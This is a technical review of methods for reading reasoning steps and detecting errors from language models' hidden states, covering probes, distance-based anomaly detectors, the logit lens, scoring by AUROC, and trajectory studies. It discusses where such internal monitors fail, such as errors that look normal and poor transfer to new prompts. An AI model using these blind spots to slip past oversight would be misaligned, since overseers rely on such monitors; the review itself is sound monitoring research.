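# Reading reasoning steps in a language model's hidden layers, and detecting errors and anomalies there

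## Hidden states, reasoning steps and how detectors are scored

A language model that solves a problem step by step writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call all the reasoning from one attempt at one problem a trace. As it writes, the model works out each next word from lists of numbers called hidden states, which often contain several thousand numbers each. Anyone who runs the model can save these lists. Researchers, mostly in work from 2025 and 2026, try to tell from them whether a reasoning step is wrong or whether the model arrived at it in an unusual way.

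Reading the text a model writes is easier than reading its hidden states, and has long been the main way to check what it is doing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word "monitorability" for how well people can judge, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, whether it works as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes ordinary mistakes among the things an overseer may need to catch. But newer models do more of their work without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, and gives this as a reason to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

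How useful it is to inspect hidden states depends on what information they add to the text, and on whether a detector built on one model and one set of problems also works on others.

### A grid of vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The layer adds both results to the vector, so a token's hidden state at layer 20, meaning its vector at that point, is roughly its starting vector plus the contributions of twenty layers. The model uses the newest token's vector from the final layer to compute a probability for every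 token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden states don't change when the model generates later ones. The hidden states of a chain of thought therefore form a grid with one row per layer and one column per token. Gemma 2 9B, the Google model tested in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. A trace of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, produces 42,000 vectors, or about 150 million numbers.

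Most detectors use only one layer or a few neighbouring ones, which researchers usually choose by trying every layer. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues chose layers 23 and 24 of two Qwen3 models this way in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026). Yuan, Su and colleagues found the clearest sign of coming errors between 70% and 85% of the way through the model's layers in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

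### One vector per step

What counts as a step is largely a convention. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), Sun, Dong and colleagues instructed their models to begin every step with the word "Step". When they dropped the instruction, Llama 3.1 8B still numbered its steps in 64.5% of its answers to grade-school problems; the rest came as paragraphs, lines, lists or one solid block. Subhnil and colleagues split traces at blank lines and merged neighbouring blocks until each held at least 400 tokens, so a "step" in their data can contain several small deductions. *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) inserts a special delimiter token between steps in the training data and reads the hidden state at that token.

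Each step then needs a single vector, the step vector. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, take the mean over the step's tokens at one layer:

h_t = (1/n) · (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n)

Here a_1 to a_n are the hidden states of the n tokens in step t. Another choice is the hidden state of the step's last token, since attention can by then have gathered whatever in the step matters for what follows. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this method. Sun and colleagues read the token just before the next "Step" marker, which is usually nearly equivalent. The numbering is offset, however, because the vector just before "Step 3" reflects the work up to the end of step 2, and the one before "Step 1" comes from before any reasoning.

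Some methods are more elaborate. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* joins the states before, at and after a chosen point into one vector of 10,752 numbers, then compresses it to 128. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes a detector that keeps a running maximum, the largest value so far in each dimension of a transformed hidden state. A brief spike then stays visible to the end of the trace, whereas a mean would dilute it.

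It is hard to say in general which method is best. Averaging over 400 tokens can hide one wrong digit. Using a single token avoids that but requires choosing the right position, which is easy to get wrong. In about half of the traces of Subhnil and colleagues, the position used for the final step was actually in an earlier step, and the team did not rescore its results with corrected positions.

The step vectors of a trace, taken in order, form its trajectory. Some detectors treat reasoning literally as movement through space and measure its speed and changes of direction.

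### Probes

The commonest tool for reading a hidden state is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from it. Most probes are logistic regressions. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p(error | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it.

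Training finds the weights. Yuan and colleagues first rescale every dimension to mean zero and unit variance. They then minimise, over N traces,

−(1/N) · Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + ‖w‖² / (2C)

where y is 1 for a trace that ends in a wrong answer and 0 for one that ends in a right answer. The first part punishes confident predictions that turn out false. The second punishes large weights, and the constant C sets how severely. Without some such brake the method would be close to useless here. Yuan and colleagues had 100 training problems and hidden states with far more dimensions than that, and when dimensions outnumber examples a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, whatever they are.

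For this reason, a probe's score is meaningful only on problems it was not trained on. Training probes on shuffled labels is a further check. Sun and colleagues trained probes to recognise a step's number and got accuracies between 0.83 and 0.93 on freely formatted answers, compared with an average of 0.59 for probes trained on shuffled labels.

A good score shows that the hidden state contains the information. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* points out. To find out, researchers have to intervene by copying hidden states from one run into another (activation patching) or adding a chosen vector while the model generates (steering), and check whether the output changes. Some also train their probes on the output of a transcoder, which is trained to replace part of a layer. Its features are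 far more numerous and easier to interpret, and only a few are active at a time.

### Distance from a reference set

A probe needs examples of what it should find. A detector based on distance needs only a reference set of examples taken as normal, and it flags any new hidden state that lies far from them as suspicious. Ordinary distance is a poor measure of "far" because hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a shift of the same size can be normal or very unusual depending on its direction.

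The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. It goes back to 1936, and *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) credits work of 2018 with the version now common for neural networks. For a vector x, and a reference set with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The covariance matrix records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to dividing each deviation by that dimension's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them, and taking the square root of the sum.

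Suppose two uncorrelated dimensions have mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) lies 3/2 = 1.5 standard deviations out along the first dimension, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1.5. The point (0, 2) lies 2/0.5 = 4 standard deviations out along the second, so its distance is 4. The second point is nearer to the mean in ordinary distance (2 versus 3), but a detector with a Mahalanobis cutoff of 3 would flag it and not the first.

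Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which makes the covariance matrix hard to estimate. For vectors of 3,584 numbers, it has about 6.4 million distinct entries. Principal component analysis can help by compressing the vectors first, keeping only the directions of greatest variation. But in the example above, keeping only the direction of greatest variation would discard the second dimension, so the point (0, 2) would sit exactly at the mean.

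The distance also works best when the reference vectors follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which they often do not. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 image models and traced the method's uneven results to large differences in vector length. Scaling all vectors to the same length consistently helped. A nearest-neighbour distance, which measures how far a new vector lies from the closest reference examples, does not assume a Gaussian distribution. The plain Mahalanobis distance has a more basic weakness, which neither change resolves. According to *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), it catches inputs that differ greatly from the reference set but often misses those that resemble it, and a wrong step in a mathematical argument very closely resembles a right one.

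### The logit lens

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a score for each vocabulary token. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. This gives the token probabilities the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used the lens on a tiny transformer that learned to do modular arithmetic without writing out its intermediate results. Given the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the model must compute 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, and answer 16, the remainder after division by 50. Across many such problems, the lens assigned the unwritten middle result (13 in this example) an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, depending on the position.

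Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, and its output can be read directly. But it can only show what a single vocabulary token can express, and no token means "this step divides by zero". Its token lists also tend to make less sense in the lower layers, because the matrix is suited to the vectors at the top.

### Errors and anomalies

Error detectors are trained on traces or steps that a person or program has labelled right or wrong, and they learn what separates the two groups. Anomaly detectors are trained only on normal examples and flag whatever departs from them. This makes them attractive for catching failures that nobody has seen yet, including cases where a model reaches an ordinary-looking answer by an anomalous mechanism. However, they can flag steps that are unusual but correct, and miss errors that resemble the normal examples.

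A hidden state can be unusual without indicating an error. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a Gaussian to the hidden states at each layer of three older language models, using 1,000 ordinary English sentences as the reference set. In the lower layers, the words farthest from the fitted distribution were mostly rare words, which are not errors. A detector of this kind applied to mathematical reasoning might well flag an unfamiliar symbol or a change of topic.

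An error also need not be unusual. The same experiment included sentences that break grammar ("the boy eat the sandwich"), misuse a verb ("the house eats the sandwich") or are merely implausible ("the customer served the waitress"). In the best of the three models, grammatical faults stood out from the earlier layers on, and misused verbs from later ones. The implausible sentences looked normal by distance at every layer, although the models' final outputs separated them from sensible ones about as accurately as they did the other two kinds.

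Results for reasoning models are similar. Subhnil and colleagues took 76 traces in which one step had made the correct answer unreachable, and measured how far each step lay from the steps of correct solutions to the same problem. At every layer they tested, that step was no farther away than the others. The sample is small and some of the vectors may come from the wrong position, so the result is only suggestive. Alvarez and Baheri, whose own detector relies on geometry, concede that in principle no purely geometric method can be sure to find a mistake if the model's hidden states remain indistinguishable from those of correct reasoning.

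*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a related criticism that applies to classifiers in general. Distance methods measure whether an input produces atypical internal representations, but their users want to know whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. No refinement of the distance completely removes this mismatch.

### Scoring a detector

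Most detectors put out a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which it becomes an alarm. The usual summary measure, AUROC, avoids the choice. It is the chance that a randomly drawn bad case scores higher than a randomly drawn good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly flagged, for every possible cutoff.)

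If two wrong steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right steps score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of a wrong and a right step. The wrong step scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUROC measures only the ranking. The detector in the example misses one of the two errors with a cutoff of 0.6 and both with a cutoff of 0.95, but its AUROC is the same. This matters in practice. The main probe of Subhnil and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.81 at predicting whether a trace ends in a right answer, but at a cutoff of 0.5, on the larger of their two models, it still passed 81% of the traces that a single step had ruined.

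Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% detection. This is the share of good cases a detector flags when its cutoff is low enough to catch 95% of the bad ones. In the small example, the detector has to catch both wrong steps, so the cutoff drops to 0.4 and one in three right steps is flagged too. A detector that finds most errors easily but barely detects the last few can have a high false positive rate on this measure even when its AUROC is good.

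Neither figure accounts for the base rate, which is how common errors are. Suppose a model produces 10,000 steps, 2% of them wrong, and a detector catches 90% of the wrong steps but also flags 10% of the correct ones. It finds 180 of the 200 errors and wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 correct steps, so fewer than one in six of its 1,160 alarms are right. If 30% of the steps were wrong, 79% of the same detector's alarms would be right. At the 2% rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8% for half of the alarms to be right.

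This problem is worse in long traces for any method that treats the first alarm as the location of the first error, as Alvarez and Baheri's does. If the false positive rate is 10% per step and false alarms are independent, only about 12% of traces would have no false alarm in twenty correct steps.

The highest achievable AUROC can also be below 1.0. On multiple-choice questions, some right answers are lucky guesses, and nothing in the model's output distinguishes them from answers it knew. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates the limit for one model that answered 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions correctly. If the model guessed evenly among the options whenever it did not know the answer, more than half of its correct answers were luck, and no confidence signal computed from its output could exceed an AUROC of 0.735.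 Althoubi measured 0.605, which is a better result relative to that ceiling than relative to 1.0.

Scores from samples of one or two hundred problems are also noisy, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods means little. Yuan and colleagues scored their probes by cross-validation on the 100 training problems and again on 200 new ones. The AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.724 for one model and rose from 0.703 to 0.811 for another.

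Althoubi advises judging a signal by the decisions it improves. He used confidence signals, some of which ranked answers well, to weight the votes among a model's eight answers to the same question. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark did significantly better than a plain majority vote. Cutoffs also transfer poorly between model families. When Althoubi fitted a combination of signals on one family and applied it to another, the ranking mostly held, but in one case the error in the stated probabilities grew three and a half times.

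### Text, length and other simple cues

A hidden state is a fixed function of the text so far, so the same model given the same tokens produces the same vectors, apart from small numerical differences. Subhnil and colleagues conclude that a hidden-state probe can never beat the best possible detector that reads the text. Hidden states can still help because the model has already processed the problem and the reasoning in ways that a simple text classifier could not reproduce, and a small probe can pick up the result. How much they help in a given case has to be measured against a text baseline, which is a detector for the same task that is given only the written text.

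Studies differ widely on how much probes outperform text baselines. Yuan and colleagues compared a probe on the first reasoning step with a classifier that counts words in the same step, and got an AUROC of 0.79 for the probe and 0.59 for the classifier. Subhnil and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they gave their text baseline eleven features of the whole trace, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. Their probe scored 0.81 on both models, while the baseline scored 0.78 on one and 0.77 on the other. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 the team had set in advance as the minimum that would count.

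Part of the contrast is surely due to the baselines. Word counts from one step are weak evidence and don't take the problem itself into account, while that step's hidden state can carry information about it. A large gap over such a text baseline may therefore be due more to the baseline's weakness than to the hidden states.

How much hidden states help also depends on what is being predicted. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they improved the prediction of whether an answer would be correct by only 2.4 percentage points over features of the prompt, which is within the noise. The gain was 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would decline to answer or make something up. This difference seems natural, because the model's late hidden states are part of how it declines, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

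Cues cruder than wording, such as position and length, can do surprisingly well. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) tested ways to recognise the kind of reasoning operation a passage performs. Position alone was informative, although hidden states did better on all three models. Length is the main baseline to beat when predicting correctness, because harder problems tend to get longer answers and more wrong ones. Althoubi found that length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 across eight models on a standard set of 500 competition problems.

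Answer length can also affect signals that seem to measure something else, such as a model's doubt. Longer answers contain more words such as "maybe" and "wait". Counting these words gave an AUROC of 0.807 for one model, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, once Althoubi removed the part of the count that length predicts.

A probe can pick up length in the same way, without anyone noticing, and then perform worse on new material. On the four other benchmarks in Althoubi's experiment, the AUROC of length dropped by 0.08 to 0.22 in all eight models, and in most of them it dropped more than that of any other signal.

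## The path of numbered reasoning steps through a model's hidden layers

Hidden states reflect a reasoning trace's progress as well as its content. Sun and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether each numbered step of a solution occupies its own region in the space of hidden states, and whether correct and incorrect solutions take different paths between these regions. They found the regions easily, and probes for them also worked on other tasks. The paths of correct and incorrect solutions differed only late in the solution, and a detector based on that difference did much worse on new material.

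### A region for each step

The team used three variants of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base variant was trained only to predict text. The instruct variant was further trained to follow instructions, and R1-Distill was trained on chains of thought written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The main problem set was GSM8K, which has 7,473 grade-school word problems for training and 1,319 for testing. For harder problems, the team used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions. They prompted the models to write numbered "Step" markers and a fixed marker before the final answer.

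The team took the hidden states at every layer just before each "Step" marker and just before the answer marker in each solution. Each state is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The team then trained one probe per step number at each layer. The probe for step 3, for example, classifies whether or not a state comes from just before "Step 3".

The probe for step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer in all three variants. This was easy because the state before "Step 1" belongs to the end of the prompt, which is the same for every problem. The probe for step 2 reached the same accuracy by layer 2. Probes for later steps became accurate only at deeper layers. For step 5, accuracy at the lowest layer ranged from 0.58 in the base variant to 0.77 in R1-Distill, and it passed 0.90 only after layer 6.

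At the lowest layer, the probe for the answer marker was more than 99% accurate in R1-Distill, but only 80% accurate in the instruct variant and 93% in the base variant. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning training makes the approaching end of a solution visible at earlier layers. But a hidden state at that layer still consists largely of its token's starting vector, so the probe may just recognise a token that R1-Distill tends to write before the marker.

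The accuracies for later steps are also less impressive than they look. A five-step solution supplies six states, only one of which precedes "Step 5", so a rule that always answered no would score 0.83. The accuracy for step 5 was 0.85, barely higher. That is far above the 0.59 scored by the shuffled-label probes, but those probes probably scored so low because the team weighted the training examples to keep probes from benefiting from always answering no.

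Probes trained on one variant mostly worked on the others. At the best layer, nearly all were more than 90% accurate. Averaged over all layers, accuracy was lower. It exceeded 90% in 17 of the 36 transfers and was lowest, at 77%, when the step 4 probe was trained on the instruct variant and tested on R1-Distill. The base variant already has the regions, so they do not come from training in reasoning.

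The probes also recognised steps in answers that the model wrote without any instructions about format, although the hidden states had an average cosine similarity of only 0.41 to the original ones. When the team left out every answer that used "Step" markers and split the rest at paragraphs, lines or sentences, accuracy at the best layer was still at least 0.84 for every step.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the regions track progress in the reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that they track position in the text. In a numbered solution, the model can attend to the previous step's number, and in an unnumbered one, later paragraphs have more text before them. The shuffled-label control cannot distinguish between these explanations because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both position and progress. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers some support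 for progress. Its linear probes recovered the fraction of a trace that a model had completed, though less well on long traces. A count of past tokens gives only a rough estimate of that fraction, which also depends on how much text the model has yet to write.

A step's number is easy to see in the text, so nobody needs hidden states to find it. But a probe trained to predict something else can exploit the position information in those states. If states from late positions come from successful runs more often than states from early positions, a probe that recognises only position will seem to predict success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this with two extra probes. One is trained on random labels that are the same for all states at a given position, so it can succeed only by recognising positions. The other is trained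 on the real labels after they are shuffled among the states at each position, so it can succeed only by learning each position's success rate. Subtracting their AUROCs from the real probe's shows how much of its performance comes from information other than position.

### Where right and wrong solutions part

Sun and colleagues compared paths by measuring the distance between successive saved states in the final layer of the instruct variant. Each state comes from just before a marker, so each distance is how far the state moved while the model wrote one step.

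| Step the model writes | Average distance, right solutions | Average distance, wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 170.11 | 169.83 |
| Next to last | 79.91 | 75.65 |
| Last | 115.01 | 101.62 |

Correct and wrong solutions move about the same distance over the first step. Wrong solutions move about 12% less over the last step, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two groups do not overlap for either of the last two steps. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the vectors, shows the same pattern. It is 0.72 for correct solutions and 0.71 for wrong ones over the first step, and 0.35 and 0.29 over the last.

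These are averages over many solutions, and a single distance gives little information about a single solution. The team therefore trained logistic regressions to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. The main classifier used the state before the answer marker and the change over the last step, compressed to 128 dimensions. Its AUROC averaged 0.83 across layers and peaked at 0.87 in layer 29. Classifiers given only the first two or three saved states averaged between 0.61 and 0.63.

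Averaged over three random seeds, the main classifier scored 0.85 at its best layer, higher than the simple alternatives. The number of steps alone scored 0.65, and features from the logit lens, such as how spread out the token probabilities were and how highly the answer marker ranked among them, scored 0.77. The classifier still scored 0.85 when the team resampled the data to give right and wrong solutions similar lengths, so length explains little of its success.

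In Sun and colleagues' averages over seeds, the classifier scored 0.859 using only the compressed state before the answer marker and 0.853 when the change over the last step was added. Both figures vary by a few hundredths between seeds. These averages do not support the paper's argument that the route matters as well as the place where the model ends up. A single vector from the end of the reasoning seems to contain everything the classifier used.

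By that point the model has written out the entire solution, so a person or another model could check the arithmetic. The experiment didn't include such a check for comparison. It shows that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the step count or the model's token probabilities do, but not whether they contain more than a careful reader could get from the text. The early steps, where a warning would save the most work, gave little signal.

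### What carries over to other tasks

The team then applied both kinds of probe, without retraining, to MATH-500, free-form answers to GSM8K problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. The correctness predictor has an AUROC of 0.87 on the task it was trained on.

| New material | Accuracy, step 3 | Accuracy, step 4 | Accuracy, step 5 | Accuracy, answer marker | AUROC, correctness |
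|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| MMLU | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K, free-form | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The correctness predictor clearly became much less useful, although the columns are not directly comparable because accuracy and AUROC are different scales. On free-form answers, it did worse than the plain step count had done on the original answers.

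Sun and colleagues suggest that each task has its own typical errors and its own range of solution paths. This may explain the drops on MATH-500 and MMLU. It fits the free-form answers less well. The problems there are of the same kind and only the prompt has changed, yet the drop is the largest of the three. The predictor must have depended heavily on what states look like just before a particular marker in a particular layout. Anyone using such a detector would have to refit it after a change of prompt, and perhaps of model, since the experiments cover only one model family at one size.

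### Steering toward an average correct path

The team also tested whether these signals could help correct or control the reasoning. In one experiment, it inserted text that prompted more reasoning just before the model wrote the answer marker. Doing this in every solution lowered accuracy by 1.6 points with "Step", 30.5 with a phrase beginning "Wait", and 36 with one beginning "Hmm". The team then inserted text only in the 12.3% of solutions that the correctness predictor flagged. There, "Step" raised accuracy by 0.9 points, while the "Wait" and "Hmm" phrases still lowered it slightly.

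The gain is so small because the extra step fixed few of the wrong solutions and broke some correct ones. The predictor flagged about 162 of the 1,319 test solutions, of which only 90 were wrong. The extra step fixed 26 of those 90 and broke 14 solutions that had been right. The predictor helped mostly by leaving the other solutions unchanged, and flagging a wrong solution did not give the model a way to fix it.

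A more elaborate method steers the model toward an average correct path. The team collected the final-layer states of correct training solutions, compressed them to 128 dimensions, and averaged them separately for each step number. If z_j is the compressed state before step j in a new solution and μ_j the average for that step, the deviation is

δ_j = ‖z_j − μ_j‖

This is a distance from a reference set, although the team used labelled errors to set the cutoffs. If the current deviation or the sum of deviations so far is too large, the method moves the hidden state part of the way toward μ_j, and the model continues from there. It can do this several times in one solution.

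On problems that took the model six steps, accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.04%, and on seven-step problems it rose from 67.69% to 75.38%. It hardly changed on problems of five steps or fewer. At least 97% of the originally correct solutions stayed correct. The gains are promising, but the groups are small. The percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers among 171 problems and 5 more among 65. Without a comparison to equally strong pushes in random directions, it is hard to be sure that the gains come from the correct path and not from the disturbance itself.

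There is better evidence that the model uses information about how near it is to finishing. Sun and colleagues computed the average difference between the states before "Step" markers and the state before the answer marker. Adding this vector during generation shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it lengthened the reasoning. Moderate strengths changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, but high strengths sent the model into repetitive loops.

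### Whether errors move more or less

In the Microsoft experiment, wrong solutions moved less through hidden space near the end than correct ones did. Other teams have measured such movement and found results that seem to conflict with this and with each other. The results depend largely on what each team counts as movement.

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) measured the angle between successive moves from token to token in two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The cosine was about −0.4 in law, science, programming and mathematics, so each move partly undid the one before. Unrelated points would give a similar result. For three independent points a, b and c with the same spread, the expected cosine between the moves b − a and c − b is roughly −0.5, because b appears in both with opposite signs. Anderson sees the zigzag as a universal rhythm of transformer reasoning,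 but most of it may only reflect that neighbouring tokens are different words with different vectors.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, nevertheless found a signal in these jumps. Their score, which needs no training, measures how far each token's hidden state lies from the previous token's. It gives the most weight to the layers that changed the current token's hidden state most, then averages over the trace. The weighting is so sharp that usually only one layer per token counts.

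In reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, correct solutions had larger jumps. On MATH-500, the score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78, 0.69 and 0.74 in three sizes of Qwen3. Token count predicted it about as well, at 0.78, 0.71 and 0.70. For the middle model, the score remained informative among traces of similar length, so it contains some information that length does not. On questions that mainly require knowledge, the score's AUROC was 0.69, 0.68 and 0.70, somewhat lower for the smallest and largest models and nearly the same for the middle one.

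The pattern did not hold for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Sun and colleagues studied. The unweighted average jump had an AUROC of 0.40 on MATH-500 and 0.39 on GSM8K. Values below 0.5 mean that wrong solutions tended to have longer jumps. The weighted score was only slightly better than guessing, while the number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.79 on MATH-500.

Within the same model, wrong solutions seem to move farther from token to token but cover less net distance over the last step. These findings are compatible because a path that zigzags more can be longer and still end nearer its start.

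Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, measured this directly with a method called TRACED. They looked at the final layer and used labelled traces to pick out eight directions in which right and wrong reasoning moved most differently. In that small space, they computed how far a trace of T tokens got per token,

M = ‖z_T − z_0‖ / T

together with how sharply its path bent. Right solutions got farther and bent less. The team also reports that wrong solutions had much larger token-to-token variation, which fits the picture of a great deal of movement with little net effect.

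However, dividing by T makes the measure depend on length. A trace that ends 40 units from its start has M = 0.1 after 400 tokens and 0.05 after 800. Since wrong solutions are often longer, some of their apparent lack of progress could be due to their length. Performance was about the same for problems that needed few, several or many reasoning steps. This counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, because solutions with the same number of steps can have different numbers of tokens.

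Length can distort such measures, as *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) shows in a study of problem difficulty. The team measured a path's directness by dividing the distance between its start and end by its total length. In a random walk with moves of equal length, this ratio is about 0.1 after 100 moves and 0.05 after 400, so it falls as the walk gets longer even if the way it moves stays the same. Harder problems had less direct paths at first, but generally more direct ones once the team removed the part of the ratio that could be predicted from the number of tokens. The effect was clearest in competitive programming, where the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 in reasoning models and −0.04 in ordinary ones. In mathematics, the correlations were only 0.05 and −0.11.

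Gjølbye and colleagues add that step-by-step analyses like Microsoft's do not address this problem. The objection applies more to the raw distances in Microsoft's analysis than to its correctness predictor, which still worked after the resampling by length.

A similar pattern appears over whole conversations. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took one hidden state per turn as a model worked through tasks with a simulated user. In all six combinations of task and model, failed conversations reversed direction more strongly between turns and spread out less over time. The average cosine differed by only 0.03 to 0.15. Failed conversations were also longer, which by itself makes a path more crooked, so the team compared states turn by turn to reduce this effect.

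*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PULSE, a method that averages the hidden states of a single reasoning step's tokens at each layer and follows this average up through the model. Steps with a factual error had more volatile paths, especially in the middle and upper layers. The difference remained when the team compared steps of similar length and layout.

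PULSE measures how volatile a step's path is by dividing each move between neighbouring layers by the distance between the start and end of the whole path. It treats angles the same way. If two steps each travel 10 units in total, but one ends 8 units from its start and the other 4, the ratio of total distance to start-to-end distance is 1.25 for the first and 2.5 for the second. PULSE therefore measures how indirect a path is, as TRACED does, but across layers instead of tokens.

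| Method | Movement between | What it measures | Wrong reasoning, compared with right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Steps | Distance covered while writing a step | Covers less distance late in the solution |
| Furuya and Tanimura | Tokens | Average size of the jumps | Smaller jumps in reasoning models, larger unweighted jumps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics |
| TRACED | Tokens | Net distance per token, and bending | Gets less far and bends more |
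| PULSE | Layers | Moves and turns relative to the whole path | Takes a more roundabout path |

Much of the disagreement comes from these differences in measurement. A path can have less net movement and more detours at the same time, and three of the four results show some version of this combination.

The choice of model probably explains some of the rest. PULSE's results come from two non-reasoning models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Furuya and Tanimura also measured plain movement between layers. On mathematics, wrong solutions moved more in both of their non-reasoning models, with AUROCs between 0.26 and 0.38, while in Qwen3 correct solutions moved more or there was no difference. On questions that mainly test knowledge, which are closer to PULSE's medical questions, the non-reasoning models showed hardly any difference, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

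Studies still disagree on whether hidden states move more in wrong traces or in right ones. Jiang and colleagues report larger token-to-token variation in wrong traces generally, and their models included two reasoning models, one of them a version of Qwen3 4B. Furuya and Tanimura found larger jumps in right traces from Qwen3 4B. TRACED stretches the hidden space to give more weight to directions with more influence on the next word. This may be enough to reverse the result, but neither team applied both measures to the same traces. Until somebody does, designers of detectors cannot safely assume that wrong traces move more, or less, than right ones in an untested model.

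On familiar tasks, measures of movement also do little better than ordinary probes. For R1-Distill on GSM8K, TRACED reached an AUROC of 0.81 and a plain linear probe 0.80. On medical questions with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, PULSE scored 0.75, against 0.74 for a probe that reads all layers but ignores their order. Its lead was larger on biology questions, which were not in its training data, at 0.79 against 0.74. TRACED also kept some of its accuracy on new kinds of task. Jiang and colleagues recovered most of the loss only by shifting its measurements by the difference between the averages of the old and new tasks, which requires sample traces from the new task.

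## Predicting from hidden states that a solution is wrong

In the Microsoft experiment, hidden states gave a useful warning of a wrong answer only near the end of a solution. In May 2026, Yuan and colleagues at the University of Southern California went further, arguing that language models detect their own reasoning errors from the first step onward, express confidence anyway, and cannot use the signal to correct themselves. Their probes predict wrong answers, but the evidence that the models detect their own errors is much weaker.

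### A probe on the last token

The team had each model solve MATH-500 problems in numbered steps, with one trace per problem. It saved the hidden state of each trace's last token and trained a logistic probe on 100 of these states to predict whether the final answer was wrong. It chose the layer with the highest average AUROC in five-fold cross-validation on those 100 traces. For five of the nine models, it also tested the probe on 200 new problems.

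| Model | Correct solutions | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65% | 0.76 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 53% | 0.96 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33% | 0.98 | not tested |
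| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |

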